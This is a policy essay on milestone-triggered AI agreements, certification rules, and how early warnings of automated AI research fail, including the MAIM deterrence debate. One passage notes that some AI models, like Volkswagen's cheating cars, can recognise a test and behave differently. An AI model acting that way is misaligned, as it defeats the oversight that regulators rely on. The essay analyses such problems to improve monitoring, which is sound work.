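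Even a well-rehearsed government would struggle at the highest speeds. Cutting the response from 49 days to ten would probably require AI systems to help check the evidence, and officials would need a way to know those systems were reliable. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance in ten days by more than it now does in three months. Some restraints therefore need to be in force before the emergency. A compulsory wait between generations, like the one Amodei proposes, is well suited to this because it applies without anyone having to detect an explosion first.

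## International agreements that take effect at a milestone

A trigger in one country binds only the companies there, which could lose ground to rivals abroad. A conditional agreement is meant to solve this by making the trigger international. States agree on the terms now, and their duties begin when a designated authority certifies that AI research has reached a named milestone.

Defence alliances already use commitments that take effect when a specified event occurs. NATO's members agreed in 1949 to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and they have invoked that clause once. They invoked it provisionally on 12 September 2001 and confirmed the decision on 2 October, after American officials had briefed them on evidence that the attacks came from abroad. Confirmation took 20 days, even though much of the world had watched the attacks on television, and it relied on evidence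 from the country that had been attacked.

### Why states that disagree could still sign

Like people who disagree about the future, a worried state and a sceptical one can both accept limits that start only at a milestone. Let *p* be a state's own estimate of the chance that AI research reaches the milestone while the agreement lasts. Let *b* be the benefit to that state if both sides then hold back, *c* the cost of holding back, and *k* the cost of preparing, such as training inspectors. If holding back has no benefit unless the milestone arrives, the two kinds of agreement are worth

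limits from today: p × b − c

limits from the milestone: p × (b − c) − k

Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.1.

| State's estimate of *p* | Limits from today | Limits from the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The sceptical state would refuse limits that start today but would sign the conditional agreement. With these numbers, any state that put the chance above 5% would also sign it.

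The result depends on somebody noticing when the milestone is crossed. If half of all crossings went unnoticed, the conditional agreement would be worth nothing to the sceptical state and only 0.7 to the worried one, half as much as limits starting today. Much of the disagreement between people who want triggers and people who want immediate limits is about how likely a missed warning is.

A state that thinks *c* is larger than *b* also gains nothing from a conditional agreement. A government that expects to be ahead when the milestone arrives may value its lead more than the other side's restraint. Signing is easier before anyone knows who will be ahead, but the US government believes it already knows. A sceptical state might also sign because it never expects the duties to apply, then withdraw when they begin.

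### From sharing an alert to stopping work

The duties in such an agreement could range from a phone call to a halt in research.

| Duty | What a state gives up | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Share an alert | Some secrecy about how far its developers have got | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents |
| Open consultations | Some freedom to act before talking | The US-Soviet commission that met regularly under the missile treaties of 1972 |
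| Admit inspectors | Commercial or military secrets that inspectors might see | Short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Slow or stop | Progress, and possibly a lead | The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, though this follows a calendar instead of a milestone |

Treaties that impose heavier duties take longer to negotiate. Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade of talks before it opened for signature in January 1993, and it took effect only in April 1997. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR model forecasts that AI will do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. If the 2028 forecast is right, a treaty with inspectors would probably arrive too late unless states had already written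 most of it.

Countries that agree to slow or stop would also have to decide whether to do so at the same time. Suppose one country's developers are nine months ahead when they reach the milestone. If each country stops only when its own developers get there, the follower catches up within nine months. If both stop together, the follower stays behind for as long as the halt lasts. The leader would presumably insist on stopping together, and the follower would want something in return, such as access to chips or to the leader's models.

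The two sides may also disagree about how large the lead is. Trump says the United States is ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months. If Trump is right, a joint halt would preserve a much bigger American lead, so China would probably demand more in return for agreeing to one.

### Whose certification counts

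Under the simplest rule, each government certifies milestones for its own developers. This protects secrets, but a government that wants its companies to keep going can decline to certify. If the other side decides instead, a country that is behind could declare that a milestone has been reached to slow the leader.

A combined rule can reduce both problems. Suppose that each country's AI institute recognises a real crossing 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there has been none. If their mistakes are independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

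| Who must certify | Real crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute | 96% | 19% |
| Both institutes | 64% | 1% |
| Two out of three, with one from a third country | 90% | 3% |

An alert or a round of consultations could start when either government's institute certified that the milestone had been reached, because a false alarm would do little harm. A halt should require certification by two of three institutes. Including a third institute catches many of the crossings that a unanimity rule would miss, and it stops either side from blocking the agreement alone. In practice the institutes' mistakes would be correlated, since all three would depend on the same companies' data. Two of them would also answer to governments with an interest in the result.

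States then have to decide whether an objection suspends the duties. If it does, any state can escape them by objecting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead despite objections unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No state has demanded one, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other even when the rules favour the accuser.

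The World Trade Organization uses a similar default for disputes, in which a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. But the organisation has had no working appeal body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. An AI agreement would need to keep working if a member refused to appoint anyone. Its duties could start provisionally, continue while a panel considered any objection, and lapse after a fixed period if the panel had not confirmed them.

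A milestone can bind both countries only if each can verify the same few facts about the other. Before the milestone, each must be able to confirm that the count includes every large developer, including government laboratories, and that both countries measure against the same baseline. Afterwards, each must be able to confirm that the restricted work has actually slowed and has not moved to an undeclared data centre. Verification does not have to reveal how anyone's models work. IFP recommends that the US government and industry jointly develop the tools, including a fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor computing power without the other country's help. Much of this work is still at the prototype stage, so an agreement signed soon could rely on it for heavier obligations only later.

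### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The closest precedent for a duty to warn other states is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Experts drafted the convention in about four weeks that summer, and it took effect in October.

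Under the convention, a state must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that the accident could physically affect. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later reports cover its cause, its likely course, the weather, radiation readings and any steps to protect the public. The duty applies to both actual and likely releases of radioactive material, if they could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. Each member also names a contact point available around the clock.

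An AI agreement could copy most of this. It would need a named office on each side, a short standard notice, updates as the facts changed, and a duty to notify once a milestone was likely rather than only after it was reached, all of which would cost very little.

The convention requires little of a state after it gives the warning. The state does not have to shut down the reactor, admit inspectors or wait for anyone's agreement before restarting. Notice is due "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and an AI agreement would probably include a similar exemption for military research. Members can also opt out of binding arbitration, as both the United States and China did.

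Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the state where an accident happens decides whether it qualifies for notification. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility, and the convention had no means of settling the matter.

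In 1986, Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had reported the accident. If AI research sped up in another country, a foreign government might see no sign of it until new models appeared, so it would depend on being notified far more than Sweden did. A state also has less reason to report an AI milestone than a nuclear accident, because the milestone may be an achievement it wants to keep secret, and news of it could provoke a rival to speed up. An AI agreement should therefore let an international body question a government about an event it has not reported, as the International Health Regulations do.

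### Proposals that use a milestone

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *Time* magazine in November 2024. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come.

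*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more detailed treaty. It would require audits of any model developed with more than a set amount of computing power, and of the developer's information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

This design uses the amount of computing power to determine who comes under supervision, because it is fairly easy to check, while a pause requires a judgment that risks are unacceptable. However, a company could greatly speed up its research with a model below the computing threshold, particularly as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. The agreement could also use a measured pace of progress or a share of automated work to trigger supervision.

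The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also uses a milestone in its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. By contrast, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict large training runs and dangerous research from the start. This avoids having to certify that a milestone has been reached, but it loses the states that would sign a milestone-based agreement only because they expected the milestone never to arrive.

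IFP proposes joint guidelines rather than a treaty. The US government would use its dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines. IFP says the aim is to create "option value", meaning that governments could still reach an agreement later without committing to one now. Guidelines need no vote in the US Senate and are easy to revise, but a government can also ignore them as soon as they become burdensome.

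The same plan calls for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. Beijing may see these controls as contradicting the proposal for a joint slowdown. In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new US chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The controls could make China more willing to negotiate, since a country that expected to catch up soon would have little reason to accept a joint slowdown. But China would also have little reason to sign if it expected the controls to continue regardless. A promise to relax some controls once verification worked might reconcile them with the agreement.

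In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow down that depends on rivals provably slowing too, not on a milestone. This condition protects a cautious company from slowing down alone, but it also lets any participant block the slowdown. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still have not. A milestone agreement among the few countries with frontier developers would be less vulnerable to being blocked, provided it could take effect without other countries joining.

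### What employees and heads of state asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. According to IFP, the letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good response. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have said publicly that they would support managing the pace.

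The letter is a useful sign that people inside the companies want their governments to coordinate. But it includes no milestone, and its signatories cannot commit their employers, let alone China.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September, before the annual UN meeting. It was signed by 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

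That last phrase describes a conditional agreement with a fairly light duty, to meet and talk. It is the most prominent government support the idea has received. But the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds or who would certify them, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. A capability threshold might also miss a company whose research had doubled in speed before its models could do anything new.

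Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) adds that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either. The countries that signed could still usefully agree on a definition of a milestone and train evaluators, since having a text ready would save time if the larger powers later decided to join. Brakel called the proposed institution an excellent first step, but warned that governments must not protect AI companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

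### The US-China channel and dialogue

The United States and China have gone further with each other than either has with the UN. Their negotiators first discussed AI in September, during trade talks (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led that session. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

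The channel is meant for sharing alerts, which is the lightest of the possible duties. Bessent said in November that each side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should follow an alert. For nuclear accidents, the 1986 convention specifies at least who staffs the channel and what they must report.

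A channel could be valuable even without a milestone. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how the US or China could reassure the other if one of its AI agents accidentally got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. The victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A quick message would look better than silence, even though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

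Chinese officials appear to want more detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described possible topics for the November dialogue, based on conversations with people close to the talks. China and the United States could agree on grades of risk and on what counts as a serious loss of control. They could also agree on which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to report. Of these topics, shared grades of risk come closest to an agreed milestone. But the post's examples are models that escape or go out of control, so the grades might not cover AI research that speeds up as its developer intended.

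Bessent's list has a similar gap, because a model that a company uses only to build its successors may never be released. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin in late November, left the same gap by proposing developers' duties before release as the next subject.

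Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to a UN body but not to a deal between two leaders. In that case, a milestone would be more likely to appear in a bilateral agreement.

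The summit's most specific result was an understanding that no major military operation should start without a person being involved, which Bessent described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The understanding is a standing rule with no milestone, and it does not cover research.

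The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the dialogue would follow on 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade talks. It is unclear whether the session took place or what it produced. Holding it alongside trade talks gives AI the attention of senior officials who already meet regularly. However, a dispute over chips or tariffs could delay discussion of AI safety, and the officials taking part may know more about trade than about how AI models are trained.

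A treaty that slows research seems a distant prospect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

A shared definition of a doubled research pace would fit that description. The two governments could add it to the events that the channel covers. A government that reached the milestone would only have to notify the other and meet within, say, two weeks. Neither would have to slow down or open a laboratory to outsiders, and officials would learn whether they could agree on a measurement before anything important depended on it. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

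## How warnings fail

Any law or agreement that uses a milestone as a trigger depends on how often the alarm is right. If real danger is rare, most alarms will be false even when the test is fairly good. The test can also become less accurate over time, because companies, officials and rival states change their behaviour once an alarm has consequences.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5% chance of a dangerous acceleration in any quarter. A test detects 80% of the dangerous quarters but also raises an alarm in 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would detect 40 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 harmless quarters. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be correct, or about 30%.

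A second, independent test with the same error rates would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms but only about 10 of the 95 false ones. When both tests fired, the danger would be real about 77% of the time.

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% |
| One test, no alarm | 1% |
| One alarm, which a second test contradicts | 9% |
| One alarm | 30% |
| Two independent alarms | 77% |

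These results depend heavily on the starting figure of 5%, which nobody can estimate well. A single alarm would be right only 7% of the time if the true figure were 1%, but 67% of the time if it were 20%. Two officials who agreed on the quality of a test could therefore still disagree about what its alarm meant if they assumed different starting figures.

An alarm doesn't have to be probably right to justify a response. Officials should respond when

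p > F / (F + M)

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *F* is the cost of responding to a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss. The rule compares two expected losses. Responding wastes *F* if there is no danger, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, while waiting costs *M* if the danger is real.

If a miss costs 100 units, the rule gives a different threshold for each response:

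| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Inspection | 2 | 2% |
| 60-day wait between models | 25 | 20% |
| Halt | 100 | 50% |

With these costs, quarterly reports are worthwhile even after a test has found nothing. One alarm justifies an inspection and a 60-day wait, but a halt needs two independent alarms.

The rule assumes the response works. If officials respond so slowly that a 60-day wait prevents the harm only half the time, they should count only half of *M*. The threshold for the wait then rises from 20% to 33%, and one alarm is no longer enough. People also disagree about *M*. Someone who set *M* ten times higher would impose the wait at a probability of 2.4%, so better tests would not settle the disagreement about when to act.

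### Two tests that use the same data

Two alarms are much stronger evidence than one only if the tests' errors are independent. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing. The satellite alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds, which could not have produced a false alarm on the radar.

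Tests of research automation would rarely be so separate. An automation index and an estimate of the pace of progress may both rely on the company's list of its models. If the company leaves out an unreleased model, both tests can miss it. If the company scored its early models too low, two estimates of the pace based on those scores would both be too high.

Suppose the second test repeats the first one's answer half the time, because both rely on the same figure, and is independent the other half. If both tests raised an alarm, they would then be right only 41% of the time, instead of 77%.

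The remedy is to base the second test on evidence that the company doesn't produce, such as a data centre operator's power records, confidential interviews with staff or outside tests of released models. This evidence is often less precise. Power records, for example, show how much computing a company did but not whether a person or an AI system chose the experiments. But a less accurate test can be more useful if it is independent. If the second test caught only 60% of real cases and gave false alarms in 20% of the others, an alarm from both tests would still be right 56% of the time.

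### Rules that wait for harm

A warning can also fail when a test is accurate but the escalation rule doesn't use its result. Gomez and colleagues studied this problem by writing escalation rules for AI incidents and trying them on ten cases. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, using rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety as models.

An assessor works through the criteria in order:

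- whether AI helped cause the incident;
- whether the incident falls within the rules' scope;
- whether it belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation, such as theft of a model's weights or a developer losing control;
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was;
- whether containing it needs international coordination;
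- whether it did irreversible damage that affects other countries;
- whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it. The researchers also varied the facts of each case to see what would change the result.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage. Two led to alerts. The framework discarded the other three. In one of these, OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent conversations its systems had flagged. The user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed at the first step because AI had not caused the shooting, even though the company may have had a warning. A trigger for research automation could fail in the same way if officials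 had to prove that AI had caused a speed-up before they could investigate it.

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that make existing rules miss incidents. All four bear on research automation, though not equally.

**Waiting for confirmed harm** is the most serious problem for research automation, because the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after someone has suffered harm. A developer may see a dangerous event without seeing its effects, and the people who see the effects can't see the event. The study supports escalating before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Research automation clearly meets the third condition, and it would meet the first if progress sped up enough. The likelihood of severe harm is disputed, so the argument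 supports an early notice better than an early halt.

**Warnings can fail when each incident is judged alone.** At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A rule applied to one image at a time would miss the scale of the harm. EU financial regulation avoids this problem by making firms combine computer incidents that share a root cause. For research automation, this pattern is the easiest to fix, because quarterly reports would add up the small changes.

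Warnings can fail when nobody can test whether a threshold has been met. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no agreed way to measure it. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially faster" has the same weakness. The EU's financial rules set more exact thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. An AI law could be just as exact about the pace of progress, but it would also have to specify the baseline for comparison.

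**Treating a lasting condition as an event.** OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That harm has no clear beginning or end. Counting it as a trigger would keep the alarm on permanently, while excluding it would leave the harm outside the rules. Research automation is also a continuing condition, so its triggers can fail in the same way.

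The study is a useful check on the design of rules, but it can't show how well they would work in practice. The researchers judged a small set of incidents with their own framework, and other assessors might have reached different conclusions. None of the incidents involved research automation. The study also didn't include a sample of harmless events, so it provides no estimate of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

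### Measures that lose their meaning

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The share of research that AI leads is informative partly because a company currently has little to lose by measuring it honestly. If a law required a 60-day wait once that share reached 50%, managers would have a reason to list people as the leaders of projects that AI was leading.

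From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

The equivalent for AI would be to examine a random sample of a company's everyday work, instead of relying on a demonstration the company had prepared. The Volkswagen case suggests that this can work, but the discovery came five years after the first cars went on sale, so a regulator would need to sample from the start. It would also need protected logs, because some AI models, like Volkswagen's cars, can recognise a test.

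Regulators can also reduce the reward for cheating. If a 60-day wait begins when a company's pace reaches 2.0 times the baseline, a company at 2.0 that reports 1.9 avoids all 60 days. If the wait instead grows by six days for every tenth above 1.0, the same false figure saves only six days. But the company then has some reason to argue over every tenth, not just the one next to the threshold.

Looking for suspicious figures is less promising. Tax researchers can detect manipulation when unusually many people report incomes just below a threshold, but they have thousands of returns to compare. With six frontier developers, a company that reports 1.9 could be cheating or reporting accurately.

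### Thresholds rewritten as they come near

A warning can fail even when the measurements are accurate, if people loosen the threshold. The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets allowed for no erosion of the rubber seals in their joints. Engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, and again after several later ones. The shuttle had returned safely each time, which made it easier for managers to treat the erosion as acceptable. In January 1986 a joint failed, and the *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

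Anthropic revised its definition of a doubled pace in July 2026, the same month that METR thought Anthropic's models might already have met the threshold. The timing does not show that the company was trying to avoid a declaration, and it later declared that it had met the revised definition. But a government relying on the company's definition could not have known whether the old wording would have triggered a warning sooner.

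A government could let a company correct a bad definition without letting it avoid a warning that was already close. It could require the company to report under both the old and new definitions for a year, or apply the new definition only to models whose training starts after the change. Reporting under both definitions fails when the old measure stops working, as METR's time horizon did when models outgrew its tasks. The company would then need a regulator's approval for the replacement.

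Governments also change their own limits. Since 1960, Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit more than 75 times. A law could require officials to publish their reasons before they raised a threshold for AI research, but a later legislature could still change that law.

### Alarms that officials learn to ignore

With the illustrative error rates above, quarterly tests of six developers would produce about three alarms a year, about two of them false. After several years of mostly false alarms, officials might investigate only half of them. They would then respond to 40% of real dangers instead of 80%, although the test had not changed.

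In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so people had little reason to pay attention to it. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with alerts that had expiry dates. It later added bulletins and repeatedly issued a new one when the previous one expired. An expiry date therefore helps only if renewal takes some effort, such as presenting new evidence.

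Gomez and colleagues recommend that alarms for conditions that never end go off when something changes abnormally. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI research, a regulator might investigate if the share of AI work that people checked fell by more than a third in one quarter.

That rule would catch a sudden drop but could miss a gradual one. If the share fell by a fifth every quarter, it would never set off the alarm, yet after two years people would be checking only about 17% as much as before. The rule therefore needs a fixed minimum. It also needs reliable data on what is normal, but according to the study, records of AI incidents are still too sparse to provide that.

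Officials could record whether each alarm turned out to be right. If only one in ten did, they would know to improve the test before their colleagues started ignoring its alarms.

### Companies that stop measuring

A duty to report results can discourage a company from looking for them. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, companies had to give regulators the safety data they held on a new chemical, but they generally did not have to test it first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

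AI developers have a similar incentive. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. Toner and colleagues say that companies often have little incentive to spend money collecting indicators, and may share the ones that help them attract investment. Gaps in the data can also be unintentional. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that it recognised one acceleration only after it happened.

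One remedy is to require companies to take the measurements as well as file the reports, and to treat missing data as grounds for an inspection. Companies would then no longer benefit from not measuring. They could still run the required tests carelessly, so inspectors would have to repeat some of them.

Some participants at the CSET workshop that Toner and colleagues describe saw a danger in strict rules. Those with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, which a legal duty could reduce by giving company lawyers more control. A law could also lock in outdated measures. These concerns are good reasons to let a regulator update the list of measures every year and to keep informal conversations going, but weaker reasons to rely on those conversations alone, since a company can end them whenever the news is bad.

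### Notices that push rivals to race or strike first

Both accurate and false warnings can do harm if they frighten a rival. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. By September 1961, US intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. A report that a Chinese company had doubled its research pace, whether true or false, could start a similar race in AI.

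Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would disable a rival's AI project that it considered an unacceptable risk. It might begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also doubt that states would voluntarily pause when tests showed a hazardous capability, because armed forces may want that capability.

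Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research, one activity they think states should deter. Their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, says that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems doing such research. A government that certified full automation at one of its own companies could therefore be telling its rivals that the condition for an attack had been met.

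The rule for acting on an alarm also shows how dangerous this could be. If a state thinks that letting a rival gain a decisive lead would do it four times as much harm as attacking by mistake, it will attack when the probability of such a lead exceeds 20%. One alarm that is right 30% of the time would then be enough. If the state thinks the harm would be a hundred times as great, the threshold is about 1%, and it might attack even after a test had found nothing.

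Critics of MAIM doubt that states could see rivals' AI projects well enough to make such decisions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage its AI projects, when China is really building a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025 partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models. If each side fears an imminent attack by the other, both have a reason to attack first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time.

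MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that fully automated research is too late a red line, because a state might have almost no time to respond. A rival could also approach the line in steps too small for any one to seem to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the plan circular, since a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

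Others question whether the threat would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Oscar Delaney and Wildeford doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart.

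Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become decisive once AI research is fully automated. They say most projections give months to years between that point and superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They agree that poor visibility could cause a premature attack, but blame the race itself rather than their plan. In their view, talks about red lines, inspections and a known ladder of responses would make an attack less likely. This is a fair answer to critics who would leave the race as it is, but it is less convincing against MIRI, which wants restrictions to begin much earlier, with chip factories and large data centres. Such limits would be easier to monitor but would delay many benefits of advanced AI.

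Another remedy is to make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In the formula, resilience lowers *M*. A state that thought a miss would do no more harm than a mistaken attack would attack only if it believed the threat was more than 50% likely to be real, so a single alarm would no longer be enough. But resilience takes years to build, and it affects a rival's decisions only if the rival believes in it.

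Keeping notices secret from rivals is a poor substitute for explaining them. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", according to Hendrycks and Khoja, so a rival might learn of a milestone by spying and not learn what the company was doing about it. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators and clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. A notice to a rival would be safer if it included evidence of restraint, such as a waiting period that had already begun. It should also come well before full automation, while the rival still has time to ask questions.
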